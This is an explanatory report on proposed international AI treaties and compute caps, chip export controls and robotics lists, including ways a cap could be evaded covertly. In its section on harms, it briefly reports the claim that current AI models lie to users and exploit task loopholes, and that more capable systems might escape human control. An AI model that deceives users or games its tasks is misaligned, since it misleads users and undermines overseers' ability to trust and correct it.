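# International control regimes for advanced computing and robotics: rules, institutions, monitoring and enforcement

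## What a control regime is and what it would control

An international control regime is a set of agreed limits on a technology, together with the bodies, checks and penalties that make states keep to them. Governments have built such regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. Researchers have recently drafted similar regimes for artificial intelligence (AI), and diplomats have spent more than a decade arguing over weapons that pick their own targets.

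Three of the AI drafts matter most here. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting minimum safety standards. Other states would close their markets to AI products from uncertified countries. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers treaty text that would ban any AI system, civilian or military, whose development takes more than a set amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans. The halt would last until someone can build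 such AI safely, which could take decades.

*Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (Kühn, 2019) traces attempts to restrain dangerous inventions back to 1139, when Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians. Such attempts have been slow. According to Kühn, states took almost a quarter of a century to devise global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the main group that coordinates missile export controls formed almost 50 years after the first long-range rocket launches. AI agreements would need to be reached sooner than that if the people drafting them are right about the danger.

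### Regimes and the forms they take

In political science the word "regime" has a wider sense. According to E-International Relations' *International Regimes as Concept*, scholars adopted it because studies of formal organisations missed many of the ways states cooperate. The standard definition, from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations converge in some area of international relations. Principles are shared beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are general rights and obligations, and rules are the specific orders and prohibitions that implement them. States can change rules and procedures without ending a regime, but if they abandon its principles and norms they have a different regime or none. On this account, lowering a limit on AI training would be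 a change within a regime, while deciding to let everyone race to develop AI would end it.

Krasner also distinguishes a regime from a one-off bargain. In the Korean War, each side observed certain restraints, such as not bombing the other's sanctuaries. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this was not a regime, because the restraints rested on short-term interests and behaviour changed when those interests did. Susan Strange, the sceptic in the volume Krasner edited, thought nearly everything called a regime was likewise easily upset by a shift in bargaining power or perceived national interest. Her objection applies especially to AI, since Jervis found few regimes in security matters, where one state's gain tends to be another's loss.

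States can build a regime from several kinds of instrument. A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. The usual example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on it. An international organisation is a standing body with its own staff and budget. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which states founded separately from the NPT and which agrees the details of inspections with each country.

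A supplier regime is a group of exporting states that coordinate what they refuse to sell. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts four main ones. All four are informal, work by consensus and use shared lists of goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A voluntary code demands less, because states promise to behave in a certain way without taking on a legal duty. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, states promise to show restraint in their ballistic missile programmes and to give advance notice of launches. *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, from the Pentagon's technology security office (DTSA), covers that code alongside the supplier groups.

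Analysts use "regime" for all of these. *Arms control and regimes*, by the Dutch think tank HCSS, compares a US-Russian treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a treaty on observation flights with 34 parties, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group of 35 countries. Knowing an agreement's legal form helps fairly little in judging whether its members keep to the limits.

### The four parts of a regime

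Rules, an institution, monitoring and enforcement together make limits hold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides AI agreements slightly differently, into rules, an institution that also penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. Treating enforcement separately makes it easier to see where an agreement could fail.

Civil aviation, which Trager and colleagues take as one of their models, has all four. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits each state's oversight system and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of those standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

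Without standards, auditors would have nothing to measure against. Without ICAO, more than 190 governments could each interpret and revise the standards in their own way. If there were no audits, the United States would have to act on rumour or inspect the whole world itself. And if no state with a large market could deny access to it, a failed audit would lead to little more than embarrassing publicity. ICAO supplies the standards and the evidence, while states with large markets have the power to punish. Trager and colleagues copy this division of labour for AI.

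The institution matters more for AI than in some older regimes, because a fixed rule would quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls each year to about a third of its previous level. Suppose this trend held and nobody had authority to lower a treaty's computing limit. After three years, developers could stay within the limit and build systems that would have needed about 27 times that much computing when the treaty was signed.

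### How an AI system is built and run

A modern AI system is physically a very large file of numbers, called model weights or parameters, that determine what output the system produces for a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. In training, a program sets the weights by feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output falls from the target, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers usually begin with a long general phase, called pre-training, followed by shorter rounds of post-training that shape the model for particular tasks. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises the weights in this way as a training run. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference and does not change the weights.

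Both activities consume compute, the processing power used to build or run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, processors that specialise in doing vast numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft uses the combined speed of a group of chips instead.

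The drafts use two units of measurement. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. An H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the unit measures the combined speed of any stock of chips. Scher and colleagues put the speed of one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second.

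DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the Epoch AI data that Scher and colleagues use. A single H100 running at half its rated speed would take about 256 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand of them would take a little over nine days and, by Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, would draw about 10 megawatts. Regulators think they can detect large training runs in advance because finishing one in a reasonable time takes a lot of expensive hardware operating together.

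These units are imperfect measures of computing power. Chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster, and developers do much of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, which on a literal reading would leave much of that work uncounted. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. The H100-equivalent also leaves out memory, which affects how well a chip trains models, although Scher and colleagues judge it less important than speed.

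Compute is one of three essential inputs to AI, alongside algorithms and data. Trager and colleagues think it may be the easiest to control internationally because it is "rivalrous", meaning that a chip in one company's data centre cannot also be in another's. But anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them exactly and send them over the internet or carry them away on an ordinary storage device. Running an advanced model also takes far less compute than creating it, so many more people could use a stolen model than could have built it. Controls on hardware are therefore most effective before and during training. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, Scher and colleagues accept that a regime would have to control inference too, with much more intrusive checks.

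### What a robot adds

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. It has sensors, such as cameras, radar or touch pads, and actuators, such as motors, grippers or rotors, that move the robot or something else. Control software turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators. That software may be a set of rules that an engineer wrote, or it may be an AI model that a company trained in a data centre and then loaded onto a chip inside the robot.

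Robots are easier to count than the software that controls them. A factory builds each machine once and delivers it to a buyer, and an inspector can count the machines in a depot. Software can be copied ten thousand times overnight, and an update can change what every machine in a fleet does without changing how it looks. For example, two drones may have identical hardware even though one waits for a pilot's command before it fires and the other does not. An inspector could not tell them apart by counting drones, even if the count were perfect. Inspectors may also miss some of the hardware, because a small drone is much easier to hide than a data centre.

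The AI drafts include robots in their definitions, but their numerical limits apply to training runs and chips. Miotti's definition of AI covers an "embodied robot" that perceives, plans and acts, and Scher and colleagues' definition covers systems that act in the physical world. Scher and colleagues also list self-driving cars among the applications they do not want to restrict.

### The harms these proposals aim to prevent

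Loss of control over AI is the main worry behind the strictest drafts. Scher and colleagues argue that training produces weights nobody can read in useful detail, so developers can neither write a chosen goal into a model nor confirm which goals it has. Existing models, they say, already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. In their view, a far more capable system with the same defects might pursue aims that humans could no longer stop, and human extinction could follow. The evidence for that last step is mostly expert judgement. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. This result measures how worried researchers are and doesn't establish how likely the outcome is.

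A criminal group or a government could misuse even an obedient AI model, for example to attack computer networks or design a biological weapon. Trager and colleagues point out that such a weapon could be released far from the country where it was designed.

An arms race would make both dangers worse. Miotti's preamble mentions races between corporations as well as between countries. Trager and colleagues explain that firms under competitive pressure spend less on safety, and that governments relax the rules to help their own firms win.

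The weapons talks concern machines that kill without a human decision. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomous weapons "unpredictable" in a way that a bullet is not. Once someone has activated them, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Red Cross wants humans to retain control over the use of force. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in use in some conflicts.

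Each of these harms calls for a different sort of limit. Someone who fears loss of control will want to cap training everywhere, because a single breach could be enough to cause it. Someone worried about misuse will want to guard model weights and monitor who runs the models. A rule on autonomous weapons has to say what a human must decide before a machine fires. The drafts also disagree on whether standards can work at all. Trager and colleagues base their proposed organisation on minimum standards and tests for dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues reply to proposals of this kind that nobody, including any international standards body, yet knows how to give an advanced AI human values. If they are right, certification would approve systems that no inspector can confirm are safe. But they could be wrong, in which case a halt lasting decades would give up a great deal for little benefit.

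### Two separate tracks

Most drafts cover computing. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and find that they rely largely on controlling the hardware needed to build frontier systems. None is in force, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. In November 2026 the Russian daily Коммерсантъ reported, in *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, that five years of talks between governments on AI safety had brought no progress. It also relayed the view of a project named AI100 that only cooperation between the United States and China could produce rules.

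States discuss robots mainly in the Geneva weapons talks, where they agreed the same month to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The talks run by consensus (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026), so any one country can block a proposal.

No single regime for computing and robotics exists. Trager and colleagues would govern civilian and military AI separately because they expect arms control to be slow and do not want civilian rules to wait for it. They hope that monitoring techniques tested on civilian companies will later help govern armed forces.

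## Where the rules draw the line on computing

The drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Miotti both ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but inspectors can only enforce a limit on something they can measure, and nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

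### What a rule can count

A developer can estimate the total FLOP of a training run before starting it, so a government can refuse permission before the model exists. But a cap on training FLOP misses improvements from other sources, such as better algorithms, cleaner data, or running a finished model longer on each question. It also catches some harmless projects, because a large run for a medical model counts the same as one for a general-purpose model.

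A cluster's speed limits how fast its owner could train a model, whatever the owner claims to be doing, and inspectors can calculate that speed from the hardware without reading any code. A threshold based on speed also covers scientific supercomputers that never train an AI model. An owner can stay below it by training for longer on a slower cluster or by spreading the chips over many buildings.

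A limit on the number of chips a country holds would restrict everything the country could do with them, including running models. It would also lengthen breakout time, which is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden capability once it starts violating the rules. Neither draft includes such a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place may make breakout time too short. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them. They keep the chips because they want people to go on using today's AI. A limit on the number of chips would become outdated as chips got faster, so a national limit would need to be set in H100-equivalents, while export controls usually set their thresholds for single chips.

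A limit on measured capability targets the danger directly, so it would catch a dangerous model however little compute went into it. But testers need a finished model, and by then someone could have copied or stolen its weights. Tests also become outdated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, saturate within years or even months. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, a pass mark no longer separates them.

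Both drafts back up the compute cap with a ban based on capability. Miotti's would prohibit human-level AI regardless of how much compute it took. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so their draft would by law treat unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser would have to prove the breach, but not that the developer intended to build superintelligence.

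### The tiers in the two drafts

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, anyone may do a training run below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the run in advance to the agreement's technical body and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques from an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

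Scher and colleagues chose these numbers cautiously because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They expect models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, but they want a buffer in case algorithms improve. Models trained with around 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, and a hobbyist would not use that much by accident. Monitoring runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also let the technical body see how quickly models of a given size were improving.

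Advocates of compute limits cite arms control treaties as precedents. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit that avoids disputes over what a vaguer term would mean. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, so the signatories had to scrap dozens of capital ships. The comparison is limited because FLOP is only a proxy for capability, and research can increase the capability obtained from a given amount of computation. A warhead's yield measures its destructive power directly, so 150 kilotons will be no more destructive after ten years of research.

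A separate hardware limit requires any cluster faster than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if links of more than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if their owner networks them to work on a job together. Two servers with eight H100s each are therefore just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. Scher and colleagues picked 16 because very few individuals own that many and because smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find. They accept that the technical body might have to reduce the limit to eight.

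Miotti proposes two compute thresholds. States would ban developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above the "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP and the moratorium threshold would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. Miotti calls both numbers imperfect proxies for capability that states will have to update as algorithms improve.

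The ban on possession makes this treaty much stricter than it first looks. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people using them, so they prohibit only large modifications, by capping post-training at 10²³ FLOP. Miotti wrote the treaty in 2023, when fewer such models existed. Today a government that took the possession ban literally would have to search private computers for copies. If states later lowered the threshold, they would also outlaw models that were legal when developers built them.

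### How long it takes to reach a threshold

A simple formula connects the limits on training with the limit on hardware:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long.

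| Training FLOP | What the drafts do above this level | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti: safeguards required | 43 hours |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: approval and monitoring | 18 days |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues: ban on post-training | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Both: ban on training | 5 years |

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times for the same number of chips, with 10²² operations taking 7.3 days and 10²⁴ taking two years. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. On either estimate, a small undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold fairly easily but would need at least two years to reach the ban.

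The limit on post-training is easier to break in secret. Sixteen undeclared chips would exceed it in six months, or in about ten weeks under Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Someone could therefore break the agreement by modifying an open-weight model on hardware that nobody has to declare. Miotti's danger threshold is so low that a single chip would cross it in about a month, so regulators would have to deal with individual researchers as well as large companies.

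More chips shorten these times. A thousand chips at 40% utilisation reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days, and ten thousand do so in just under three. The cap alone would barely delay a large data centre, so inspectors would have to notice within days that declared chips had started a forbidden run.

### What better software does to a fixed cap

The estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that used training compute most efficiently when released, and estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall each year. "Catch-up" means reaching a capability level that an earlier model had already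 reached.

There are good reasons to suspect that this figure is too high. Later developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Later models were also more often trained in step-by-step reasoning, which can improve scores by making them use more compute at inference. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter called the figure an overestimate for similar reasons. But Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, agreed there that a threefold fall is too low for catch-up progress.

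Other estimates do not settle the matter. Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on a single scale and find efficiency gains that are higher than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and concludes that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. According to the same review, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

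A treaty is very sensitive to this disagreement because the gains compound. Suppose the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP and progress continues at a steady rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years, in FLOP at the treaty's start | Cap that would hold capability constant after three years | Time until an unmonitored 10²² run matches an original 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
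| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 years |
| 16 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years |

The bottom row is best read as a warning about extrapolation. The 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count, all running at H100 speed and 40% utilisation, would need about ten months to do 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Estimates of catch-up progress describe how little computing developers need to repeat what someone has already done. They are a poor guide to how far a small run could go beyond the best existing models.

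The last column depends less on going beyond the frontier and is more worrying for the agreement. At a tenfold yearly gain, a run that nobody has to report would, after two years, produce a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned. Sixteen chips could do it in 18 days. Lowering the training cap would not be enough, because the cluster limit would have to fall too. Even at the slower threefold rate, that limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, less than one chip, after three years. Scher and colleagues see the same problem and expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

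All of this assumes that progress continues under the treaty as it did before. Scher and colleagues want to slow it by combining the cap with a ban on research into better algorithms. If Epoch AI is right that most of the gain may come from better data, the ban would also need to cover how developers select and produce data. Scher and colleagues do include data in their definition of the methods used to build frontier models.

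### Computing that the cap undercounts

Scher and colleagues set the limit for post-training ten times lower because post-training can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. Their text applies the limit to each run, so a developer might try to divide a large modification into several smaller runs. Inspectors would see any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse to approve it. A developer who kept every run below 10²² FLOP would need more than ten to exceed 10²³ FLOP in total, but the tiers would not bring those runs to the inspectors' attention.

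Inference is harder to regulate. A model can often give better answers by doing more computing on each question, and none of that computing counts as training. Scher and colleagues regard OpenAI's o-series models, which work this way, as an early sign that training compute may come to matter less. Miotti mentions new prompting techniques, which improve a model's performance without changing its weights, as another reason thresholds will have to change. The cluster limit helps a little, because running models on a large scale requires chips in a declared facility. But Scher and colleagues would allow those facilities to keep running old models, and a total for training FLOP does not measure the performance a user can get from a model.

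Spreading a run over many sites is already illegal under their definition of a cluster, since chips that work together on a job count as one cluster however far apart they are, but it might go unnoticed. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days at 40% utilisation, the rate assumed for a single site. Ordinary internet connections are slow, so the chips would spend more time waiting, but even at 10% utilisation the run would take only 72 days. At 2025 prices the chips would cost around $50 million, which is too much for hobbyists but well within the means of a government or a large company. In April 2026, MIRI returned to the question of whether covert distributed training could undermine international restrictions.

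The cluster limit works well against accidents and small groups, but it depends on other evidence, such as chip sales and informants' reports, to work against a determined state.

### Whether any threshold can last

As long as software keeps improving, no single limit on training compute can separate safe training from dangerous training for long. Setting the limit very low makes it last some years longer but restricts a lot of harmless work in the meantime. Both drafts accept this in principle, but they differ on whether revisions to the limit can keep up with improvements in software.

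Miotti would have states meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, and later have an international agency adjust both thresholds. An annual review could cope with a threefold gain but looks slow for a tenfold one, and progress is sometimes uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They would let the head of their proposed technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, subject to approval within thirty days.

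States could instead write a cap into the treaty that falls by a fixed factor each year without a new negotiation, but they would have to agree on the factor. After three years, a cap that fell tenfold a year would be about 37 times lower than one that fell threefold a year. The estimates are so uncertain that a government that wanted looser rules could easily find a respectable study to support a smaller factor.

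Capability tests could better inform these decisions. Scher and colleagues would have experts evaluate models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If those models improved faster than expected, the technical body would know the cap was too high. Ho and colleagues built a single scale that might help. It compares models that took different tests, and they find it can detect rapid accelerations in progress. Using tests to adjust the cap makes more sense than replacing the cap with tests, because a compute limit can stop a run before it starts. Testers can then check whether the limit still matches the danger.

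This would work only if the warning came early enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what might happen once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Better software could then produce still better software without new chips, and adequate safeguards could quickly become insufficient. Nobody knows whether this feedback loop would occur. If it did, a technical body that revised its limits every month could still act too late, and the agreement would have to stop development before the loop began. Scher and colleagues give this as one reason for setting the cap low from the start.

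Governments are discussing a much more modest threshold. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the US and China to negotiate comprehensive AI governance, but think they might agree on when to notify each other of an accident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggests one trigger could be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Applying such a threshold would not require counting FLOP, and better algorithms would not make it obsolete, but it would take effect only after something had gone wrong.

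## Export controls on chips, computers and robots

The existing limits on computing are export controls, national laws that require a company to get its government's permission to sell certain goods abroad. The most important controls on AI chips are American. They restrict what China and some other countries can obtain, but they don't limit the size of the models American developers can train. No government enforces a cap on training compute like those in the two drafts.

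### How a licence decision works

Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 10,000 H200 chips from Nvidia. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Nvidia first checks the Commerce Control List, the US government's catalogue of dual-use goods. It compares the chip's specifications with entry 3A090, which covers AI chips, and finds that the H200 far exceeds the threshold. Exporters call this step classification and normally do it themselves.

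Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will use it. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 advanced chips needed a licence for export to about 40 countries. They also needed one for export anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia. Exporters such as Nvidia must also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names organisations that face extra restrictions.

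Nvidia then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls. Until January 2026, BIS would have presumed that it should deny the application. It now reviews the H200 and similar chips case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the applicant must certify that US customers have enough supply, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and provide safeguards on who will use them, including remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau also cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers.

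US law still applies after delivery. If the buyer resells the chips to a company in another country, that sale is a re-export and may need its own US licence. The law also covers many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so the United States can regulate a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. For breaches without criminal intent, BIS can still impose a civil fine of twice the value of the sale.

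### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It was an informal body based in Paris, with no founding treaty, and it eventually had 17 members. They agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others for an exception, which any of them could block.

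Policymakers argued repeatedly over computers. Lindsay Rand (2023) recounts in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies* that in the 1970s American and British policymakers agreed on restricting high-end computers but not on whether to control cheaper ones. CoCom based its limits on performance, and within a few years ordinary office machines exceeded them. Manufacturers outside the committee sold comparable machines, so when limits were out of date, members lost sales without denying the Soviet Union much. For this reason, the United States allowed sales of IBM AT-class desktop computers to the Soviet bloc in 1989.

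The limits kept rising after the Cold War. In 1996 an American company could sell a civilian buyer in Russia or China a computer rated at up to 7,000 million operations per second without a licence. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, about 27 times higher. An AI agreement would face the same pressure to raise its limits, but better algorithms would be a reason to lower them.

CoCom also had trouble with cheating. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had told Japanese officials that they were simpler models. The US government found out only after the machines were in use.

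CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree by consensus on a list of munitions and a list of dual-use goods. Each member then writes the lists into its own law and decides which exports to allow, and no other member can veto its decision. Because new entries require consensus, Russia can block them. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers without waiting for consensus. The American threshold for AI chips is not on the Wassenaar list either.

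### Which robots, machine tools and drones are on the lists

Three supplier regimes list such machines: Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 members coordinate exports of nuclear goods. Their main entries are below.

| | Wassenaar | NSG | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Built for explosive munitions environments, hardened against more than 5,000 grays of radiation, or designed to work above 30 km; some underwater robots | Built to handle high explosives, or hardened against more than 50,000 grays | None |
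| Machine tools | Very accurate ones, such as five-axis milling machines with under 1 metre of travel that return to a position within 0.9 micrometres | Most five-axis milling machines, and other accurate tools | Machines for forming rocket parts, such as filament-winding machines |
| Drones | Able to fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes if they can also take off and stay stable in strong gusts | None | Range of at least 300 km, with the strictest treatment for those that can also carry 500 kg |

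A dose of about five grays would kill most people, so the radiation entries cover robots used in places such as nuclear plants. Ordinary factory arms, warehouse vehicles, robot dogs and humanoids are not on the lists, however capable their software is, but a component such as a thermal camera may be listed separately. Governments can also require a licence for an unlisted robot if the exporter knows that it will go to a nuclear or missile programme.

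Wassenaar once covered robots that could analyse a three-dimensional scene in real time. Its members deleted that entry, and commercial robots now commonly have this ability. The drone entries are closer to military use, but they depend on range, endurance and payload, and do not distinguish a drone that selects its own targets from one with a human pilot. They do not cover a small commercial drone that flies for 25 minutes, even if its buyer later arms it.

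### How the American rules measure a chip

Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. BIS counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations and uses the number format that gives the highest result. Multiplying by bit length makes the formats comparable, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both formats. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China.

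| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 330% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card | 330 | 5,280 | 110% |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% |

The original rule covered only chips that met a speed threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced connection speed with performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the chip (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). This measure also covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. One of the new, lower thresholds was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368.

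TPP does not account for memory, and the H20's memory moves data faster than the H100's. The H20 is therefore more useful for inference than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government required licences for the H20 too, but three months later it said it would grant them.

In December 2024 BIS also extended controls on the supplies China needs to make its own AI chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new entries for chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

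The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set limits on how much computing power whole countries could import. It divided the world into three groups. Close allies would have had nearly free access, countries under arms embargoes would have had none, and dozens of others would have faced a national cap, usually 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this grouping to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

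### Licensed sales and rented computing

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that access to the H200 would slow China's push to develop its own chips, while the United States withheld newer designs.

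The Chinese government became a bigger obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China than the US government. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about 10 Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived, which one source blamed on guidance from Beijing. Some deliveries followed, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without saying why. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

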